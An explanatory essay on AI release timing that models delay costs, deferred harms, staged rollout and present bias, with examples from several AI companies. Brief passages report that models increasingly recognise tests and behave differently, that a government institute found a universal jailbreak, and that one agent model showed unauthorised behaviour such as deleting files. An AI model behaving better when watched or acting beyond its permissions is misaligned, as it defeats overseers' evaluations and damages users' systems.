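# How AI companies weigh revenue now against safety costs later when they release models

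## What is decided when an AI company releases a model?

After training a model, an AI company has to decide who may use it and when they may start. OpenAI had set a May 2024 launch for its new model, GPT-4o, and had invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. The testers then fitted their work into a single week, despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted.

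OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process". A member of the testing team said that the week had been tight but long enough, and that managers had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. Many of the unhappy employees expected the model to pass anyway, but they objected that the date came first and the tests had to fit around it.

With every new model, an AI company faces some version of the choice between releasing now and waiting. The options are hard to compare because the company can count the sales it loses each week it waits, while the harm from releasing too early is uncertain, comes later and falls partly on people who never bought the product.

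### The five choices

The deployment decision is a company's choice to release a model widely, release it to selected users, keep it for internal use, delay it or abandon it. A company can combine these options, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners.

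Limited access can also be the first stage of a wider release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first, on 3 September 2026, to give them time to fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The company planned to reach its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers "over the coming days", as quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). Few organisations can repair much software in a few days, so the safety gained from a stage like this depends heavily on its length.

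Using a model internally is also a form of deployment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Customers can't misuse a model that stays inside the company, but the model can still do damage. After a security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. For Astra, OpenAI added an evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

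It can be hard to tell whether a company has delayed a model or abandoned it. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relying on the Wall Street Journal, called it a cancellation of a launch planned for October. Both descriptions may be fair, since a company that sets no new date and trains a successor may never sell the model it held back.

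News reports also mix up delays to release with delays to training. When Anthropic announced a pause of at least six weeks in November 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a later start to training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a later release. The difference matters financially because a release delay leaves a finished product unsold, whereas a training delay postpones a product that does not exist yet and whose value nobody knows.

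### From the end of training to release

Most large developers follow roughly the same steps after training: capability tests, safeguards, outside testing, sign-off, then monitoring and, if necessary, withdrawal. These steps can overlap, and developers sometimes return to earlier ones. Companies usually set the rules for them in a safety framework, a published document on which model capabilities require which safeguards before development or release continues. METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for halting a release. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s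 RSP v3.0*.

A company first tests what the model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. This takes time because testers have to draw out the most the model can do, and a weak attempt makes a dangerous model look harmless. In April 2025, eight OpenAI staff and outside testers complained that they now had "just days" for testing (TechBriefly, 2025). They had had six months for GPT-4, and worrying capabilities had turned up only after two. On a smaller scale, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days late, judged that the delay had improved the results, and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The first account comes from unnamed people and the second from a company explaining a missed deadline, but both suggest that hurried tests find less.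 Even with extra weeks, the results would not be certain. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and running the same tests for longer will not fix that.

If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company adds safeguards such as filtering dangerous requests, training the model further to refuse them, or checking who may have access. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", but OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient.

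Outside testing should check that judgement, but time pressure limits this testing too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak (a general method for getting round a model's safeguards) in GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A company can also decline outside testing. Anthropic did not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which cites the Financial Times.

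The release then needs approval. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment is adequate. A late start also leaves less time for this step. Before the GPT-4o launch, the testing team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results.

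After launch, the company watches for misuse and fixes the problems it finds. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, it can tighten the filters or switch the model off. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. Customers also build their own products on the model, and Bengio and colleagues observe that fixing problems after deployment disrupts those customers' operations. Being able to withdraw a model should therefore make early release less risky, but by less than it seems.

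### What waiting costs, and what haste costs

The table lists the main costs on each side. Its entries on timing and measurement are rough judgements and will differ from case to case.

| Cost | Comes from | Who pays | When | How well can it be measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Delay | The company; users also wait for the benefits | From the first week | Well, from prices and sales of the older model |
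| Customers lost to rivals | Delay | The company | Weeks to months | Partly; the company sees who leaves but has to guess why |
| Idle computing capacity | Delay | The company | At once | Well, from rent and power bills |
| Staff morale | Delay, but also haste | The company and its staff | Months | Poorly |
| Repairs | Early release | The company, and customers whose products break | Days to months | Well afterwards, poorly beforehand |
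| Lawsuits | Early release | The company and its insurers; victims bear what they cannot recover | Years | Poorly until a judgment or settlement |
| Fines | Early release | The company | Months to years | The law may set a maximum; the odds are a guess |
| Lost trust | Early release | The company, and sometimes the whole industry | Months to years | Poorly |
| Harm to outsiders | Early release | Victims and the public | Days to decades | Very poorly, since causes are hard to trace |

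Repairs, lawsuits, fines and harm to outsiders are deferred safety costs because they result from the release but come later. The company or others may bear them.

Delaying the release of a finished model costs a company the profit the new model would have earned, minus the profit the older model earns in the meantime. This is less than the new model's forgone sales, partly because many of its buyers already pay for the older model and keep paying while they wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would bring in $100 million a week and cost $40 million to run, while the older model brings in $70 million and costs $25 million to run. Weekly profit would be $60 million with the new model and $45 million with the older one, so each week of delay would cost $15 million. A six-week delay would cost $90 million, compared with the $600 million in revenue the new model would have brought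 in over that time.

If a rival launches during the delay and enough customers leave to cut the older model's profit to $30 million a week, the cost of delay doubles to $30 million. Companies therefore care about first-mover advantage, the extra market share a company wins by releasing before its rivals. Willison noted that OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at the same rate as Anthropic's Fable models. When prices are equal, customers can compare only quality and availability. It is less clear how long a first-mover advantage lasts, because customers who can switch easily can also switch back.

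A delayed release doesn't necessarily leave chips idle, because they can often run the old model or train the next one. A halt to training or research is more likely to leave them idle. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", including a two-week pause in one type of training on models it meant to release. It gave no dollar figure, but estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That extra computing is still needed long after a pause ends.

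Staff morale is a reason both to release a model and to delay it. Engineers dislike seeing finished work go unreleased, but safety staff leave when they think the company is moving too fast. For example, Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Deferred costs are easy to underrate, partly because they come later. Discounting means giving a future gain or loss less weight than the same amount today. Some discounting is ordinary business practice, since money in hand can earn a return, but the rate makes a great difference. For example, a hypothetical $100 million fine due in five years counts as about $62 million today at a discount rate of 10% a year, and only about $13 million at 50%.

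The other is that the cost may fall on someone else. An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. If a release causes $1 billion of harm and the company pays $200 million (illustrative again), the company's share of harm, written *s*, is 0.2, and others bear the remaining $800 million. Bengio and colleagues give the example of people using a system to make intimate images of others without their consent, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the cost of developing the product. Victims may also struggle to recover their losses, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because responsibility is spread across the developer, the firms that build on the model and the users.

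Some companies, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, which are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Their directors may consider harm to outsiders even where no court would make the company pay for it, but the legal form does not determine how much weight they should give that harm.

Safety and revenue do not always conflict. Business customers pay for reliability, and Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. OpenAI had to weigh GPT-6.1 Astra's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Fixing that behaviour also improves the product, because firms that give an agent access to their systems don't want it to delete their files. But customers gain little directly from a filter that keeps a stranger from making a weapon, and a biologist with honest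 purposes may find the filter a nuisance.

### Four possible causes of early release

A release is early if someone who counted every cost, whoever bears it, would have waited longer. Four causes could lead a company to release a model early, and they call for different remedies.

If companies release models too soon because others bear much of the cost of the harm, even a patient company with no rivals would do so. Courts or regulators could change its behaviour by making it pay a larger share. If the cause is instead that companies steeply discount future costs, a company would release too soon even if it had to pay for all the harm itself, because it would pay later. A charge due at launch would then influence it more than larger damages years later.

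A company might prefer to delay a release but fear that its competitors will not. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Both companies have an interest in this argument because it lets them justify their own speed by pointing to rivals. The argument could still be true, and if it is, an agreement that bound all the companies would do more than pressure on any one of them.

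Organisational routine can determine when a model is released without anyone weighing revenue against safety costs. Someone sets a date, teams book testers and plan events around it, and moving it comes to look like failure. The company could then release early even when waiting would have earned it more. The remedy would depend on who inside the company sets the date and who has stop authority, the recognised power to block or delay a release.

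The GPT-4o launch looks largely like routine rather than a deliberate trade-off. OpenAI later promised to allow more time for testing, and a member of the testing team recalled the mood as "Let's not do it again". That reaction would be odd if anyone had weighed the time saved and judged it worthwhile. But the leaders who chose May may have been considering a rival's plans, and the testing schedule alone can't show whether they were.

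## When would a company release if it counted every cost?

To judge whether a release is early, one needs a date to compare it with. A simple way to find one is to imagine a company without rivals, put a price on each week of waiting and on the harm from releasing, and find the date with the lowest total cost. Software engineers have used this method since about 1980 to decide when to stop testing a program. Economists who study AI have extended it to account for harm that cannot be undone and dangers that people may discover only by using the product.

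### A formula for the release date

A company has finished training a model and can release it today or test it for *T* weeks first. Each week of waiting costs *m*, the cost of delay. If the company released today, the expected harm would be *L*₀, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added together. Testing and repair reduce this harm at a weekly rate *k*, so that after *T* weeks L₀·e^(−kT) remains. At *k* = 0.1, each week removes roughly a tenth of what is left. The company pays a share *s* of the harm. It multiplies that future bill by a discount factor *d*, which is 1 if it gives later costs full weight and lower if it does not. Its total cost is:

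C(T) = mT + s·d·L₀·e^(−kT)

Lost profit rises steadily with time, while the expected bill for harm falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The company should keep testing as long as another week lowers the bill by more than *m*. After *T* weeks, testing lowers the bill at a rate of k·s·d·L₀·e^(−kT) a week. Setting this equal to *m* and solving for *T* gives the best delay:

T* = (1/k) · ln(s·d·k·L₀ / m)

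Here ln is the natural logarithm. If s·d·k·L₀ is no larger than *m*, even the first week of testing saves less than it costs, and the company should release today.

In an illustrative case, delay costs $100 million a week, expected harm is $10 billion, *k* = 0.1 and *d* = 1. Testing at first reduces expected harm at a rate of $1 billion a week, ten times the cost of waiting. A company that would pay for all the harm should wait about 23 weeks (10 × ln 10). If it would pay for only a fifth of the harm, its own costs are lowest after about 7 weeks (10 × ln 2).

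| | Company pays for all the harm (*s* = 1) | Company pays for a fifth (*s* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Best delay for the company | 23 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Profit lost by waiting | $2.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Expected harm left at release | $1.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Part that the company pays | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Part that others bear | none | $4.0 billion |
| Total cost to everyone | $3.3 billion | $5.7 billion |

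In both cases the company releases once the amount it expects to pay for harm has fallen to $1 billion. If it pays for only a fifth of the harm, the total expected harm at that point is $5 billion. Releasing 16 weeks sooner saves this company about $0.8 billion and costs other people an extra $3.2 billion. If its share were a tenth or less, it would not test at all.

The gap of 16 weeks equals (1/*k*) · ln(1/*s*), so it depends on how well testing works. At *k* = 0.2, it would shrink to 8 weeks. As long as the company tests at all, the gap does not depend on how profitable or dangerous the model is.

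In the formula, the release date depends on *s* and *d* only through their product, so the date reveals little about a company's motives. A company that expects to bear every cost but gives later costs a fifth of their proper weight would also choose 7 weeks. Present bias, the habit of overweighting whatever comes soonest, could therefore lead to the same release date as indifference to other people.

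### What the formula leaves out

The answer depends heavily on *L*₀, the hardest number to estimate. With *s* = 1 and the other figures unchanged, the company should release today if the expected harm is $1 billion, after 23 weeks if it is $10 billion and after 46 weeks if it is $100 billion. Two careful people in the same company could easily disagree by a factor of ten about a danger nobody has seen yet, and their release dates would then differ by more than five months. The formula also treats a certain loss of $10 billion and a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster as equally bad, though many people would pay more to avoid the disaster.

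A company can also get *m* wrong, even though it has better data. In the earlier illustration, $100 million a week in lost sales meant a cost of delay of only $15 million, which makes the best delay 42 weeks. If the finance team entered lost revenue instead of lost profit, it would calculate a best delay of 23 weeks.

Users also lose something when a company waits, and *m* doesn't include that loss. Suppose they lose $400 million a week on top of the company's $100 million. Waiting then costs everyone together $500 million a week, and the best delay for everyone is about 7 weeks, the same delay the company would choose for itself if it bore a fifth of the harm. More generally, a company that gives later costs full weight releases too early only when its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit from prompt release. Evidence that AI companies escape most of the harm they cause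 therefore doesn't establish that they release too early, since most of the benefit may also go to others.

The formula also assumes that enough testing would eventually find every danger. If $4 billion of the $10 billion came from dangers that tests can't detect, perhaps because the model behaves better when it recognises a test, waiting could reduce only the other $6 billion. The best delay would fall from 23 weeks to 18. The $4 billion would remain whatever the release date, and if it exceeded the model's value, the company shouldn't release the model at all. Poor tests are therefore a reason to spend less time testing, but they can also be a reason never to release, which the formula can't capture because it only picks a date.

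Finally, a delay may improve the product. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) considers a company without rivals whose model improves with development time, but more and more slowly. The company waits until another week of development would raise the model's value by a percentage no greater than the weekly discount rate. It therefore delays somewhat for commercial reasons alone. Qi finds that it still releases too early, because it ignores harm to other people. However, Qi doesn't count the benefits users lose during a delay, which could change the result.

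### The same problem in software

Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, credit Okumoto and Goel with the first release policy based on costs and benefits, which appeared in 1980. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set out the calculation. A program contains *a* faults, and testers find each one at a rate *b*, so that by time *T* they have found a·(1 − e^(−bT)) of them. Fixing a fault costs c₁ during testing and c₂ after release, and each week of testing costs c₃. If the program will stay in use for long enough, the cheapest time to release is:

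T* = (1/b) · ln(a·b·(c₂ − c₁) / c₃)

This formula has the same form as the AI company's, with different symbols. The testing cost c₃, which can include penalties for late delivery, replaces *m*. The extra cost of fixing every fault after release instead of before, a·(c₂ − c₁), replaces s·d·L₀. Huang and Lyu, citing earlier research, say a repair after release costs about ten times as much as one during testing.

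Software companies can estimate the detection rate from their own records. In one of Huang and Lyu's data sets, testers of a large database program removed 328 faults in 19 weeks, out of 358 eventually found. In the other, testers of a military command system removed 136 faults in 21 weeks, and the total found reached 188 after three and a half years. If detection followed the simple curve above, these figures would imply weekly rates of about 0.13 and 0.06. The 0.1 in the AI example is therefore reasonable for ordinary software.

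It is much less clear whether this is reasonable for AI, because a developer wants to reduce harm, not just the number of faults. Deiva Preetha and Ramasamy (2016), in *Importance of Release Time Determination for Success in Software Development Projects*, point out that a few faults in the most heavily used parts of a program can cause many failures, while a large number elsewhere may cause hardly any. They also criticise the assumptions that testers find faults at a constant rate and that every repair works. The assumption about repairs is especially doubtful for AI, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in one wording may still answer it in another.

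Sassenburg (2003), in *When can the software be released?*, studied a series of small cases and found that most organisations struggled to choose a release date even for ordinary software. They faced many uncertainties and had little time to compare the alternatives. The formula is better for judging a decision afterwards than for describing how managers make one.

### When a patch is enough

Software companies often release a product with known faults and fix them later. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) explains why this can be profitable. Writing a patch costs much the same whether a thousand customers install it or a million, so a company with a large market has more reason to sell a buggy product early and fix it afterwards. A carmaker, in contrast, has to pay to repair every car.

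An AI company can apply the same reasoning. If patches after release would prevent half of the $10 billion of harm at little cost, only $5 billion would depend on the release date, and the best delay would fall from 23 weeks to 16. Even a company that pays for all the harm would therefore have a sound reason to release sooner.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang also found that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, which conflicts with the view that companies always rush. The reason may be that customers gain more from early access than the seller can charge them for. But the finding is a poor guide to harm that falls on people who aren't customers. Software bugs mainly hurt buyers, who can refuse to pay much for a bad product. If an AI model helps a criminal empty a stranger's bank account, the stranger can't put that pressure on the seller.

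Patching works best on a company's own servers, where one change reaches every customer. Programs installed on customers' computers are harder to patch. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of 1,593 vulnerabilities on 8.4 million computers, describes machines that hold several copies of the same faulty code. An owner who patches one copy typically believes the machine is safe. Released weights are even harder to patch, because nobody who holds a copy has to install an update.

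*Patching the Cloud* (2015) notes that a company that runs software for its customers bears more of the cost of defects than one that sells them copies. Running a model on company servers therefore raises *s*, which favours a later release, but it also makes repairs easier, which favours an earlier one.

A patch can repair the model, but it cannot bring back someone who has died or recover personal data that a thief has copied. Even in milder cases, people's habits may persist after the fault is fixed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. A hosted model may therefore be easy to fix even though much of the harm it does is permanent, so a company that counts on patching needs to ask how much damage will occur before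 it notices the problem.

### The value of waiting

When harm is permanent, a company benefits from waiting because it can learn more before it commits itself. The release formula does not count this benefit. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions about building on natural land. Economists call the benefit *quasi-option value*, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more.

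Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the idea with a two-period calculation that is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose releasing a model now would earn $1 billion in the first period. In the second period, the model has a 90% chance of bringing $10 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of doing $20 billion in harm, and nobody can withdraw it. These figures are again illustrative, and the company counts all the harm as its own.

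Releasing now is worth 1 + 9 − 2, or $8 billion. If the company would learn nothing by the second period, waiting is worth only $7 billion, because it would take the same risk without the first $1 billion, so it should release now. But if it will know by then whether the model is dangerous, it can release it only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10, or $9 billion, and the company should wait. The quasi-option value is the $2 billion that the chance to learn adds to the value of waiting.

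Permanent harm does not always justify waiting. If the company could earn $3 billion in the first period, releasing now would be worth $10 billion and would again be better than waiting. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action but doesn't rule the action out. A company that paid for only a fifth of the harm would value an immediate release at $9.6 billion in the original example, so it would not wait for information that would be worth having for everyone else.

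Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to the spread of AI through a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back. Every year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

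In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%. A disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors that had adopted the technology would then be unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance would have fallen to about 8%. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years, or nearly 60 if the technology improves faster. The wait is longer in the second case partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it fails. Rapid growth also puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses little.

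Those decades depend on guesses about the size and likelihood of a disaster, and they concern the whole economy, so they are not advice to hold back a particular chatbot until the 2060s. The more useful result for a single company is that firms adopt the technology too soon when they pay for only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI disinformation on social media, for example, could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for the platforms.

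### What if people learn only from use?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many use the technology. They call this a simplification and accept that early use might teach people more. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) shows how much depends on this assumption by comparing "lab learning", which needs no release, with "learning by doing", where wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to be discovered.

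For example, suppose that full use of an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that the system is harmful and also does damage of 4 in each period of use. The expected value of using it for one period is 1 − 0.35 × 4, or −0.4. But a period of full use reveals whether the system is harmful. If it is, everyone stops using it. If it isn't, which has a 65% chance, they gain another 1 in the second period. The expected value over both periods is −0.4 + 0.65, or +0.25, so it makes sense to accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the system is harmful.

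If people can't stop using the system, the same decision is worth −0.8, and they should not start. At a 20% chance of harm, immediate full use over both periods is worth 0.4 even when nobody can go back. Starting with two-thirds of the users and adding the rest only if no harm appears is worth more, about 0.47. Gradual release works best in this case because it reveals the danger while limiting how many people are stuck with it.

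The table shows how the chance to learn should change the amount of early release, according to Gans. An optimist here is someone who would release the system even without a chance to learn more, and a pessimist would not.

| How people discover harm | If they can stop using the system | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Release more at first | Optimists should release less at first; pessimists may release some in order to learn |
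| By testing it in a lab | No change | Optimists should release less at first; pessimists should still wait |

Many real cases fall between easily reversible and irreversible. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines activities that are costly but not impossible to undo, and whose effects on others become clearer only once they start. An AI model that thousands of businesses have built into their products probably fits this description.

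An AI company can't choose one row of the table for a whole model, because different dangers show up in different ways. Experts can test in a lab whether a model helps with making a biological weapon, and the harm from a real attack would be permanent, so the case for waiting is strong. Gans argues that lab tests may miss other effects, such as changes in how students learn, because people adjust their behaviour over time. The hardest dangers to handle are those that tests miss and that would cause permanent harm, and these may become more common as models get better at recognising tests.

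### How small can the first release be?

Even where real use is the best way to learn about a model, a company may not need many users. Fisher and Hanemann made this point about land. Drilling a few exploratory wells can show whether there is oil off the coast, without building the whole oil field. They also thought that research without any development could answer most questions about environmental damage.

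In the original example, a company that pays for all the harm waits 23 weeks, at a total cost of $3.3 billion. If giving the model to a small group of users first doubled the rate at which the company finds and fixes problems, from 0.1 to 0.2, the company could release it to everyone after 15 weeks, and lost profit and remaining harm would total $2.0 billion. The limited release would be worthwhile if it did less than about $1.3 billion of harm, or slightly more if sales to the first users are counted.

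For faults such as bad medical advice, releasing a model to 1% of users might cause about 1% of the harm of a full release, so a limited release would be an easy choice. But for theft or weapons, one user may cause most of the damage, so who the first users are matters more than how many there are. If the stages of a release are too short, the first users take the risk and the company learns little from them.

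*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for regulators. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or should begin with a controlled trial. After a trial, it decides whether to allow public release or withdraw the system. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about businesses deciding whether to adopt AI. In Tewari's calculation, a pilot is better than waiting if and only if what the business learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

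Learning from users also does no good unless the company is willing to act on bad news. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies a developer that tests a product, releases it if the results are good enough, and keeps learning after release. The best plan sets three thresholds for the developer's confidence that the product is good. The developer should release the product if its confidence rises to the highest threshold and abandon testing if it falls to the lowest. After release, it should withdraw the product if its confidence falls to the middle threshold.

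A company that earns the same from a good product as from a harmful one would ignore all three. Henry and colleagues find that, without regulation, it would release the product at once and never withdraw it. This weakens the argument for learning by release where a company bears little of the harm, because the company then has little reason to respond to what users discover.

Henry and colleagues compare three ways to change this: make the company pay while a harmful product is on sale, let a regulator order its withdrawal, or require approval before release. If a good product benefits only the company and its paying customers, holding the company liable for all the harm leads it to test, release and withdraw at the right times. If a good product also brings large benefits to others, full liability discourages companies from testing promising products. In that case, they recommend lenient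 standards for approval and withdrawal, without liability.

Their example is a vaccine against COVID-19, for which several governments agreed to protect the makers from lawsuits. An AI company could make the same case for its own model, but it would have to show that the public gains much more from the model than the company earns. It would also need a regulator that could withdraw the model, which is impossible once the weights are released.

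## Do companies give later harm too little weight?

In the release formula, a company gives later harm too little weight if it sets the discount factor *d* too low. It can do this by discounting steeply at every horizon or by giving extra weight to the present. The company's promises can show which it is doing. A company that discounts at a steep but steady rate sees no point in a costly pause, whether today or next year, while one that overweights the present may sincerely promise to pause next year and then cancel when the time comes.

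### Steady discounting and present bias

Under exponential discounting, a cost *t* years away has the weight:

D(t) = δ^t = 1/(1 + r)^t

Here *r* is the annual discount rate. Each extra year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that someone who discounts at a constant rate and learns nothing new will still want to follow today's plan next year. If their discount rate varies with the length of the delay, they will usually want to change the plan.

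Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls quickly at first and then slowly:

D(t) = 1/(1 + ht)

A larger *h* means more impatience. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) used a version that is easier to calculate with. It gives this year and the years after it weights of 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor β, which is less than 1, lowers the weight of every later year by the same proportion, and δ discounts further at a steady yearly rate.

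| Delay | Exponential, *r* = 10% | Hyperbolic, *h* = 0.5 | Laibson's version, β = 0.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 years | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 years | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 11 years | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

In the hyperbolic column, the weight given to harm falls by a third over the first year, but by only about 8% between years ten and eleven.

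### How a company can break a promise it meant

Suppose a company has β = 0.5 and does no other discounting. Suppose also that a pause next year would cost it $1 billion and avoid $1.5 billion of harm two years later, all of which the company would otherwise have to pay for.

Today, the cost of the pause and the harm it would prevent are both in the future, so the company halves both. The pause is worth −0.5 + 0.75, or +$0.25 billion, and the company pledges it. When the date comes, the cost is immediate and counts in full, while the harm is still two years away and is still halved. The pause is now worth −1 + 0.75, or −$0.25 billion, so the company breaks the pledge, even though it has learned nothing new about the model and its rivals have done nothing.

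With a constant discount rate, the company would never pledge a pause and then break the pledge. At 10% a year, the same pause is worth about $0.22 billion today and $0.24 billion when it falls due, so the company pledges it and carries it out. At 30%, the values are about −$0.09 billion and −$0.11 billion, so the company never makes the pledge.

A company with present bias would still keep many of its promises. With β = 0.5, it would promise a pause and then break the promise only if the harm avoided was between one and two times the cost of the pause. If a pause cost $1 billion, the company would keep its promise if the pause avoided $3 billion of harm, and would never make the promise if it avoided only $0.8 billion. Present bias would have to be very strong to explain why a company abandoned a pledge whose benefits to the company were many times the cost.

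According to Strotz, people who foresee their own change of mind can either commit themselves in advance or make only plans they will later want to follow. A company could also make the pause cheaper in advance, for example by keeping cash in reserve and writing contracts that allow for delay. If this cut the cost of the pause from $1 billion to $0.7 billion, the pause would be worth +$0.05 billion on the day, and even the present-biased company would go through with it.

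### What present bias does to the release date

In the release-date example, the company that pays for a fifth of the harm tests its model for about 7 weeks. If it also halves the weight it gives to later harm, testing initially lowers its bill by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $100 million, a week. Waiting also costs $100 million a week, so the company's best delay falls to zero.

This decision leaves the company itself $0.3 billion worse off. Skipping the tests avoids $0.7 billion in lost profit but raises its expected bill from $1 billion to $2 billion. Other people bear an extra $4 billion. A company that releases early because others bear the harm gains from doing so, but one that releases early out of present bias will later regret it. Its shareholders therefore have a reason to correct present bias, even if they don't care about anyone else.

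The same company would have chosen 7 weeks of testing if it had set the release date a year ahead, because it would then have given half weight to the lost profit as well as the harm. It might well schedule those weeks for next year and then cut them once the model is ready to sell.

This calculation treats the weeks of lost profit as "now" and the harm as "later". The theory doesn't specify how long the present lasts, and for a company it could be a week, a quarter or a year. Even a very impatient manager will notice customers' complaints on launch day, so present bias should lead companies to neglect slow harms more than quick ones.

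### Can a company be present-biased?

Strotz and Laibson were describing people. In standard finance theory, a company should not be present-biased, because its owners can sell their shares or borrow if they want money sooner. Patient and impatient owners should therefore both want the company to maximise its market value, which means discounting at the market's rate. If a company is present-biased, the bias probably comes from how it makes decisions.

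One source of present bias is disagreement among decision-makers. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, proved that combining the preferences of people with different constant discount rates produces present bias, even if none of them is present-biased. For example, two directors might have equal influence, but one gives every future year full weight while the other cares only about the current year. Their average weight is 1 for this year and 0.5 for every later year, as in the pledge example. The impatient director doesn't mind a pause next year, so the pledge goes through, but the same director opposes the pause when next year arrives.

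In Jackson and Yariv's experiments, about three-quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. These were laboratory choices with small stakes. The problem also would not arise in a company whose chief executive can overrule everyone. But release decisions often involve safety staff, sales staff and investors with very different time horizons, so the same bias could easily arise in an AI company.

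Managers may also leave before the harm arrives. If a manager has a 25% chance of leaving each year, the chance of still being there in three years is about 42%. A steady risk of leaving works like a high, constant discount rate. It makes a manager less willing to pause but does not cause reversals, though a known departure date can. A chief executive who will retire in two years gives up nothing by promising a pause in three years, and the successor who has to carry it out never agreed to it.

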